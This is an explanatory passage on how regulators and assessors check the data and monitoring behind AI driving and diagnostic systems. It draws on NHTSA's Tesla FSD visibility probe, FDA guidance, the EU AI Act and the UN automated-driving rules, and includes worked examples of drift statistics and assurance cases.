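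Tesla started work on an update to the monitoring software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

The agency opened an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, on the same day it closed the first stage. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and has added six more recent incidents to it. In July the agency sent Tesla a 24-part letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which is a good model for anyone who has to assess an input check. In it, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver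 has before the system switches off. The agency also asks, for two versions of the monitoring software, how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training, validation and test data, and how many right and wrong answers each version gave.

Whether a driver can take over in time depends on how long the software takes to detect a problem and how long the driver takes to respond. Suppose a car at 110 km/h enters a dust cloud 100 metres behind a stopped lorry. If the software takes one second to recognise the dust and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking, the car will hit the lorry at full speed even though the warning worked as designed, because a car at that speed covers 107 metres in 3.5 seconds. A car that slowed as soon as visibility began to fall would have a better chance of avoiding the collision.

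Handover also depends on the driver paying attention. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they have not confirmed that it was on or established that poor visibility played any part.

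NHTSA has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and how any changes made to reduce false alarms affected the number of real problems missed. Frequent false alarms may be a good reason for such changes. In 10,000 minutes of driving with ten minutes of poor visibility, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give nine minutes of correct warnings and about 100 minutes of false ones, and drivers would soon ignore it. But making the warning quieter, or raising the threshold for giving it, also makes the monitor less effective during the ten minutes when the warning is needed.

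Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). As of early December, the investigation remains open and NHTSA has announced no recall.

### A glucose sensor that read too low

People with diabetes use readings from continuous glucose monitors to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take, and some insulin pumps use them to adjust the dose automatically. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. It had received reports of seven deaths and 736 serious injuries worldwide that might be connected with the fault. Abbott traced the fault to one production line that had made about three million sensors for the United States.

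The monitor is not an AI product, but any software that uses its readings inherits the fault. A false reading of 65 mg/dl arrives on time, in the right format and unit, and within the range seen in real patients. In response, the user eats sugar or skips insulin when their glucose is normal or high. Checking how fast the value changes would catch a sudden jump, but not a sensor that reads low for days.

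Only a separate measurement can expose such an error, for example a finger-prick test when the reading does not match how the patient feels. An automated system could require a separate measurement before acting on a long run of low values. Tesla's cameras and Abbott's sensors failed in different ways, but neither system's software had an independent source for checking a believable input.

### When the patients change

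Input checks examine one case at a time, so they can miss distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Every case can look normal despite the shift. For example, a hospital may buy new scanners, or a robotaxi company may expand to a city with more cyclists. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change, so that the same reading no longer implies the same outcome.

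This last problem affected Epic's sepsis model, which had performed poorly in the University of Michigan's evaluation, in 2020. Fever is a warning sign of sepsis, but COVID-19 filled hospitals with feverish patients who did not have bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan's committee for clinical AI switched the model off that April because of spurious alerts.

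A separate study of 24 American hospitals found that total alerts from the model rose by 43% around the arrival of the hospitals' first COVID-19 patients, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. These increases were a strong reason to investigate, but they did not by themselves show that the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were also sicker.

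### A worked drift statistic

The population stability index (PSI) is a common way to measure such changes. The developer divides an input into bins and compares each bin's share of cases now with its share in the original data:

> PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of a hospital's chest X-rays show patients standing, 30% sitting and 20% lying down. After the hospital opens more intensive-care beds, the shares change to 35%, 30% and 35%.

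| Position | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 × ln 0.70 = 0.054 |
| Sitting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lying down | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 × ln 1.75 = 0.084 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

Under a convention borrowed from credit scoring, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 counts as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a large change, so a PSI of 0.14 would usually prompt a review.

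The PSI does not measure whether the tool's sensitivity differs by patient position, so it cannot show whether the shift has made the tool less accurate. If sensitivity is the same in all three positions, the shift makes no difference. If the tool finds 95% of collapsed lungs in standing patients, 90% in sitting patients and 60% in those lying down, and collapse is equally common in each group, its overall sensitivity falls from 86.5% to about 81%. The PSI is 0.14 in both cases. A shift in real data can also be harmless. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) found that a chest X-ray model's measured performance changed little when COVID-19 arrived, although other methods detected that the images had changed.

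A PSI of zero is not conclusive either. If the hospital replaces its portable X-ray machine with one whose images the tool misreads, the share of patients lying down stays the same, so no alarm sounds. Similarly, a monitor that tracked only the share of patients with a fever would not detect a change in what fever indicates.

The conventional limits are also the same for every sample size. With *B* bins and *n* new cases compared with a very large original dataset, chance alone produces a PSI of about (*B* − 1)/*n*. For 50 scans, that is 0.04 with three bins but 0.18 with ten, which is well into the "moderate" range even though nothing has changed. A small clinic needs to use fewer bins or wait longer between checks.

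### Monitoring without the right answers

The direct way to detect a fall in accuracy is to compare the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but a hospital may learn of a missed collapsed lung late or never. Meanwhile, it can track indirect signs such as the share of scans flagged, the spread of the model's scores, how often the model abstains and how often radiologists overrule it. Each of these can change for harmless reasons, so someone still has to look at patients to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

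Rereading a random sample of one month's scans can be too small a check to show reliably that a tool is missing more cases. A hospital that takes 3,000 chest X-rays a month, 2% of them showing a collapsed lung, has 60 true cases. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 94.5% to 80%, it would miss about 12 cases a month instead of three. A radiologist who reread 300 unflagged scans would find, on average, 0.3 missed cases before the decline and 1.3 after it. The hospital would do better to add the scans that scored just below the threshold and all those followed by a CT scan, while keeping some random ones in case the tool scored a collapsed lung far below the threshold.

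In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect data shifts without knowing patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted the risk of death. Their method compared recent patients with earlier ones and detected shifts connected with the type of hospital, where patients had been admitted from and changes in laboratory tests. Retraining the model when the method detected a shift improved its predictions during the early pandemic. Retraining did require outcomes, which the team already had because it used past records, but a hospital would have had to wait for them.

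In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser and colleagues (2025) studied the related problem of recognising a single unfamiliar road image. They used four large general-purpose image models to turn images into lists of numbers, then applied five statistical methods to estimate how common similar images were in the training data. An image counted as unfamiliar if the training data contained few like it, whether because of a strange object or strange light. This worked better than existing methods, and none of the models needed examples of the unfamiliar conditions in advance. The flagged images were also more likely to cause errors in later processing.

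That last result makes the method useful for safety, because unfamiliar images are not necessarily difficult ones. A car would still need to raise the alarm early enough to slow down, and a benchmark of recorded images cannot establish whether it would. A detector can also miss a child in a familiar scene.

### The data flywheel returns only the errors somebody notices

Once monitoring finds errors, developers can feed them into the data flywheel for relabelling and retraining. Software can find some of these errors. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "Critic" model at Waymo that searches more than 100 million miles of automated driving for poor decisions and sends the difficult cases to a simulator, where the driving software practises on them.

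The loop can make a system appear to improve faster than it does. Suppose a fleet's detectors miss 100 children in a month. In 60 cases the driver brakes or the car detects the child a moment later, so the recording goes back for relabelling. In the other 40 the child steps back onto the kerb and nobody notices the error. If retraining removes 80% of the noticed errors and none of the unnoticed ones, the errors the company knows about fall from 60 to 12. The true number falls from 100 to 52, and the company does not know about more than three-quarters of those that remain. A critic model helps only if it can detect what the driving software missed, which is doubtful if both learned from the same recordings.

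A model's output can also become training labels for its next version. If a labelling program draws boxes around pedestrians and annotators approve them without much thought, any pedestrian the program missed is labelled as background in the new training data. AI-written hospital notes can pass errors into training data in the same way.

A correct sepsis alert can hide the evidence that it was correct. Gao and colleagues cite a warning system associated with the first antibiotic being ordered 1.85 hours sooner. If such an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops full sepsis, the record shows an alert followed by no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on that record learns to give similar patients lower scores. The developer needs to record which alerts doctors saw and what they did next, and have clinicians judge a sample of cases individually instead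 of using the outcome as the label.

Developers can limit these problems by adding a random sample of ordinary cases, labelled by people who have not seen the model's answer. They also need to run every new version on the trusted test set to catch regressions, which are things the model used to do well and now does worse. Tesla's internal documents often use the word "regression", and NHTSA has asked the company to define it and say whether the definition has changed.

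### Approving retraining in advance

A medical device maker that retrains its model may need new permission from the FDA before releasing it, and getting that permission takes months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes when it first clears the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

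In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make and sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another. Changes made according to an authorised plan need no new application, but they generally have to keep the device within its intended use. For example, the maker of a tool that detects collapsed lungs could plan to retrain it for new portable X-ray machines, but could not use the same plan to add lung cancer detection.

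For the portable machines, the protocol might require 203 new cases of collapsed lung in patients imaged lying down, a minimum sensitivity for that group, and no loss of sensitivity for patients imaged standing up. If the retrained model fails, the old one stays in use.

A plan does not by itself stop a manufacturer from submitting new versions until one passes. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer submits ten such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts and use new test cases for later updates. If the tool has influenced the labels on those cases, updates can keep passing while its performance steadily declines.

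American carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles and can send out new driving software without NHTSA's prior approval. This lets them fix a dangerous fault within days, but it also explains how the regulator could be investigating an update without knowing which cars had received it.

### What incident reports can reveal

American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, along with malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. The FDA publishes these reports in its MAUDE database. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reported events involving devices with machine learning and found that problems with the data going into the device contributed to more events than anything else. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. The reports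 can therefore expose bad inputs, at least when the user can see the fault.

Incident reports are much less likely to expose a model's subtle errors than its obvious failures. For example, a radiologist who finds a collapsed lung that the software failed to flag may never think of the delay as a device fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, but the rest are not necessarily safe. A product with no reports may be reliable or little used, or its errors may be hard to notice.

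Vehicle reports give a better count of crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver-assistance software was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes in the visibility investigation from these reports or the press, two from Tesla, and none from complaints to the agency. Without mandatory reporting, it might not have opened the investigation.

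Published crash reports often leave out what an outsider would need to find a data fault. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, and noted that no one had publicly connected those four with Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system) or FSD. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal filings in November and questioned how much anyone can learn from redacted records. A record number of crashes also does not show that the software has become worse, because more people may be using it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode, which would make it possible to calculate crash rates.

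The number of crashes counted depends on the definition. In its July letter, NHTSA includes crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, lawmakers asked the agency whether it had evaluated the five-second window Tesla uses for its safety statistics. In poor visibility, the system might hand over control shortly before impact. If FSD switches off in fog eight seconds before a crash, the crash counts under NHTSA's definition but not under a five-second limit.

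Carmakers' internal records also have gaps, and even a company that collects billions of miles of driving data can be unable to find its own failures if nobody labelled them when they happened. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. In a separate investigation of traffic violations, Tesla found that keyword searches returned many irrelevant records. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla buys time on FSD probe* reports that this left 8,313 records to review by hand, which would take 28 days at about 300 a day.

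For each crash in poor visibility, NHTSA now wants the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the impact, and the video. With these, an investigator can tell whether the camera was blinded, the monitor failed to detect the problem, or the warning came too late for the driver. Hospitals could attach similar details to a report about a diagnostic tool, including the original image, the model version and the results of the input checks. They would have to store these details when the tool is used, because a later software update may make it impossible to reproduce what the tool did.

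## Presenting the evidence to a regulator or assessor

Regulators, independent assessors and hospital buyers have to judge evidence they did not collect. Developers can help them by presenting an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers usually call this a safety case. The argument begins with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on residential streets at up to 50 km/h". Engineers divide that claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test result, a record or a calculation.

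In an assurance case, the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. For example, a label audit that finds 2% of bounding boxes wrong is good evidence of label accuracy but doesn't show that the dataset includes any children. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a "defeater". A good assurance case lists the known defeaters and answers them.

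### A branch for children crossing at dusk

Suppose a pedestrian detector has found all 43 children in the dusk test, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 7%. The table shows the branch of the car's safety case that depends on this result.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the hazard | hazard analysis and braking calculation | a car that recognises a child at 30 metres can stop in time | Does that hold downhill or on ice? |
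| The test data meets the requirement | a script's count, plus a check by eye | 43 crossings fit the definition of dusk and the height limit | How did the team find the crossings? |
| The crossings are real and separate | provenance records | each crossing counts as one trial | How many children, streets and evenings were there? |
| The labels are right | an audit by outside annotators | people who did not make the labels found few errors | Did anyone search for children with no label? |
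| The test is independent of training | a map of the split and a duplicate search | the detector cannot have memorised these streets | How many versions did the team try on this test? |
| The miss rate is acceptable | 43 children found out of 43 | the rule of three gives a limit of 7% | Why is 7% low enough? |
| The result applies to the car on sale | hashes and version numbers | the same model runs behind the same camera | What has changed since the test? |

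Doubt about how the team found the crossings could undermine this whole branch of the argument. Few teams have the resources to watch thousands of hours of video, so this one may have used a detector to search its recordings for children. If that was the detector under test, the test includes only children it can detect, and a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The team could instead find crossings by having people watch randomly chosen stretches of video recorded near schools.

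The crossings may also not be independent. If 12 children made all 43 on their way home along the same road, an assessor might count them as only 12 trials, which would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to 22%.

Even a true limit of 7% would allow the detector to miss one child in 14, so the developer has to show what else would stop the car. The developer might argue that the lidar detects nine in ten of the children the camera misses, which would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.7%. But this test provides no evidence of that, because the camera missed nobody. The developer would need recordings of dusk crossings where the camera failed.

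Doubts also add up along the branch. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all seven hold is about 70%. The assessor should therefore be less sure of the conclusion than the 95% confidence in the statistical result suggests.

### A branch for bedside X-rays

Suppose the developer of the triage tool has to show a sensitivity of at least 85% in patients lying down. In its test, the tool found 188 of the 203 collapsed lungs in such patients.

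| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test patients resemble those in the intended use | counts by ward, scanner and position | the images come from the kinds of ward that will use the tool | Which patients did the developer exclude? |
| The reference standard is right | three radiologists' readings and their agreement | independent readers rarely make the same slip | Did the X-ray show every collapse that a CT scan would? |
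| The test is independent of training | separate hospitals and a duplicate search | the tool cannot have memorised these patients | What was the underlying foundation model trained on? |
| Sensitivity is at least 85% | 188 found out of 203 (93%) | the plausible range, 88% to 95%, lies above 85% | How many of these patients had a chest drain? |
| The result will hold elsewhere | similar results at three hospitals | they differ in size and region | Who chose the hospitals? |
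| Staff will notice a decline | a monitoring plan | radiologists reread a sample of unflagged scans | Is the sample large enough? |

Suppose the developer answers the question about drains by splitting the result between patients with and without one. Among 140 patients with a drain, the tool found 137 collapses (98%). Among 63 without one, it found 51 (81%), with a plausible range of 70% to 89%. The test has therefore not shown that the tool meets the requirement for untreated patients. The dataset requirement also specified that most of these X-rays should show no drain, so an assessor who compared that requirement with the test data would have found the problem without running the model.

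The reference standard is harder to check from the file. If the radiologists read only the X-rays, the 203 cases leave out any collapse that the X-rays did not show, so an assessor should also ask for the result in patients who had a CT scan.

### What the FDA asks about data

The FDA does not require developers of AI tools to submit their evidence as an assurance case. Its most detailed advice on data is in the data management section of the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers training and test data.

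Applicants should name the hospitals that supplied the data and give the collection dates, size and limitations of each dataset. If they used synthetic data, they should explain how they made it and why it suits the purpose. They may remove incorrect or incomplete records from training data, but they should process test data only as the finished device would process live data. A developer who deletes blurred bedside X-rays from the test set would therefore have to show that the device itself rejects such images.

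The FDA wants to know how uncertain the reference standard is and how the developer handled unclear cases. If clinicians supplied the answers, the application should say how many there were, what qualifications and information they had, and how much they disagreed. The FDA recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions, and it asks for a plan to deal with wrong annotations. It also asks about version control and security, but AAMI CR515 covers threats specific to machine learning in more detail.

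Developers should keep test data away from the people who build the model and should generally collect it from different hospitals than the training data. They should compare the test patients with the intended population by severity of disease, age, sex, race, equipment and setting, and report results by subgroup. The FDA considers test data from a single hospital generally inadequate and suggests that at least three hospitals in different parts of the United States may be appropriate. Testing at three hospitals can expose a large problem, but a tool that passed at three chosen at random could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals, by the bound used earlier for unseen hospitals.

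Developers who start from a pre-trained model should also specify the data it was trained on. Those who adapt another company's foundation model may be unable to do this.

None of this advice is binding. The legal test for most triage tools is whether they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, which need not use AI. Reviewers can still question an applicant who ignores the advice. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising the document was among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft.

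### Generative devices

A program that drafts a radiology report is harder to test than one that flags an X-ray, because many reports can be correct. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach as competency-based. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks, then confirm the results in clinical use.

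The paper creates no obligations, but any final rules will have to deal with public benchmarks leaking into foundation models' training data. Developers would need private or newly written test cases, and the FDA would need to know who had seen them.

### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act makes much of this advice law for "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software. Developers must keep track of where their data came from, why it was originally collected, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assumed it measured. They must look for gaps and for biases that could affect health or safety. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system.

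Article 10 sets no numerical limits, so developers with 2% and 5% of their labels wrong could both argue that they had done their best. An assessor therefore still needs a dataset requirement tied to a hazard. European standards bodies are meant to supply the detail, and the law presumes that a developer who follows an officially published standard complies with the matching requirements. But these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

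The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 10 will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date is fixed even if the standards are still missing. Devices already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A triage tool first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 10 for years, depending on whether regulators treat a retrained model as a significant change. Europe's existing medical device law applies in the meantime.

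Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, which appear in a separate part of the Act's list of regulated products. The European Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The European Union already has separate approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It adopted the same requirements under two treaties with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that UNECE expects it to enter into force in January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998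 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and does not provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of those countries is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can notify the forum if it decides it cannot adopt it.

Manufacturers have to run a safety management system, submit a safety case, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and monitor their cars in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance threshold. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Evidence about data therefore reaches the authority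 mainly through the safety case, and its quality depends on what the manufacturer includes and what the assessor thinks to ask.

Several governments already want changes. Documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that in October the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for carmakers, with audited processes covering the whole life of the data. Under this plan, carmakers would not need AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Britain pointed out that some of the adopted requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Japan asked for a review of end-to-end models, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident.

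The United States has no binding rule on driving datasets. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on safety cases and data reporting.

### Standards that developers can choose to follow

ISO/PAS 8800, which sets out the dataset lifecycle for road vehicles, is a specification, not a law. A carmaker can cite it in a safety case, and a customer can require it in a contract, but no authority has to accept compliance with it as proof of safety.

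The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Its first five parts cover terminology, measuring quality, management requirements, preparing data, and oversight by an organisation's leaders. The part on measurement is the most useful for an assessor because it defines how to calculate properties such as completeness and balance, so two developers can report comparable figures. Like METRIC, it leaves the acceptable values to the developer. A certificate for the management part would show that a company has a process for controlling data quality, but an assessor would still have to check the dataset itself.

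| Document | What it covers | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | collection, labelling, separation and representativeness | advisory, and still a draft |
| FDA discussion paper | evaluation of generative devices | none |
| AI Act, Article 10 | origin, preparation, bias, gaps and errors | binding on medical devices from August 2028, not directly on cars |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | safety case, credible testing and monitoring | binding where countries apply it, expected from January 2027 |
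| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | the same | none until a country adopts it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 5259 | dataset lifecycle and quality measures | voluntary |

### Who checks, and what outsiders can see

FDA staff review a diagnostic tool before it goes on sale in the United States. In Europe, the reviewer is usually a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a government authorises to assess products. A carmaker needs approval from a national authority to sell in Europe, but in the United States it certifies its own cars and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Nine crashes had occurred before NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its datasets. The FDA would expect a device maker to describe the equivalent data in its application.

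The FDA publishes a summary of each device it clears. Readers can use Qure.ai's to calculate the tool's precision at any prevalence, but not to check a label or look for drains in the images. In Europe, manufacturers must publish a summary of clinical evidence only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes most diagnostic software. Carmakers choose what to publish, apart from the crash reports NHTSA requires. Waymo publishes unusually detailed mileage and crash figures and has released a dataset for researchers, but outsiders cannot tell from either what data its cars on the road were trained on.

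Regulators can see more than the public. Under the AI Act, European authorities and notified bodies will be able to demand access to training and test data. The FDA works mostly from the developer's descriptions and results, so a European assessor may in future be able to catch a mislabelled test set that an American reviewer would miss.

Studies of the FDA's public summaries have found large gaps. In 2021, Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 59 devices, the summary gave no sample size; 93 had no publicly reported test at more than one site, and only 17 had results reported by demographic group. The missing information about sites matters because models the team trained to detect collapsed lungs did markedly worse on patients from other hospitals. In 2024, Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed 692 devices. Of the summaries, 3.6% reported patients' race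 or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not give patients' ages.

These studies measured only what the public could read, and developers may have given the FDA much more. Both studies also covered devices cleared before the 2025 draft, which includes an example of a "model card", a short standard description of a model for users. Still, a hospital choosing between two tools has only the public summary and whatever the seller agrees to provide.

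### The dispute over burden

Industry groups accept that developers should have evidence, but object to how regulators want them to produce and share it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sent in October, argues that the amount of evidence required should rise gradually with risk, because if a small difference in classification brings a much larger burden, companies will design products to avoid the higher classification. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency". It also warns that badly judged rules could delay useful tools for patients.

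Much of this is compatible with good data assurance. A test of a specific task is easier to link to a hazard than a test of general competence, and a tool that reorders a queue needs less evidence than one that adjusts insulin. But a developer cannot judge how much evidence is proportionate until they have worked out how wrong the tool could be, and that takes data on the patients for whom it is most likely to fail.

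The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling in the United States, supported adoption of the global rules but asked NHTSA not to import them unchanged. It argues that safety cases take up engineers' time, slow software updates and shift regulation from the car's performance to paperwork. It doubts that any government has the expertise to assess them in depth. It also complains that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough.

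The last complaint is fair, since nobody can list every condition on an open road. The preference for performance tests is harder to defend. A car that passes 20 independent track tests could still fail up to 14% of such encounters, and rare failures take hundreds of millions of miles to measure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation itself quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data and methods for performance standards on automated driving do not yet exist. Until they do, an assessor who cannot examine how a carmaker gathered and checked its data has little other evidence to assess.

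Medical device makers in Europe object mainly to duplication. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) says the trade body wanted developers to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. Machinery makers won this kind of exemption, but device makers got a narrower arrangement, described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), that lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes similar ones. Removing duplicate paperwork does not make patients less safe if the remaining check covers the data.

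In January 2026 Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US FDA, spoke of eliminating at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidance and put more weight on monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). Monitoring is a poor substitute for checking data before release, because hospitals rarely learn of a collapsed lung that both the AI tool and the radiologist missed.

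The case for disclosure and independent audit rests largely on past faults that outside researchers exposed and that the people closest to the work had either not noticed or not reported. These include the reliance on chest drains, the weakness of Epic's sepsis model and the film stars in the stroke dataset.

Carmakers want to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. That would protect trade secrets and is better than no review, but people in the same company can overlook the same problems. For example, the verification engineers had never come across leakage at work, although their model-building colleagues had.

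Confidentiality is a more serious objection. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that lawyers could obtain safety cases and use a company's own analysis against it. That could discourage engineers from writing down their doubts, which would make the safety case less useful. Patients' scans also need protection. An auditor can work around both problems by examining a random sample in the developer's own secure system and publishing only the findings. This need not take long. The audit of 600 road labels described earlier takes about five and a half hours of annotators' time.

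Developers can also publish counts without releasing any images. Reporting the results for the triage tool above as "137 of 140 with a drain, 51 of 63 without" would not reveal trade secrets or identify patients, and a hospital that wanted the tool for its emergency department would know to test it first.
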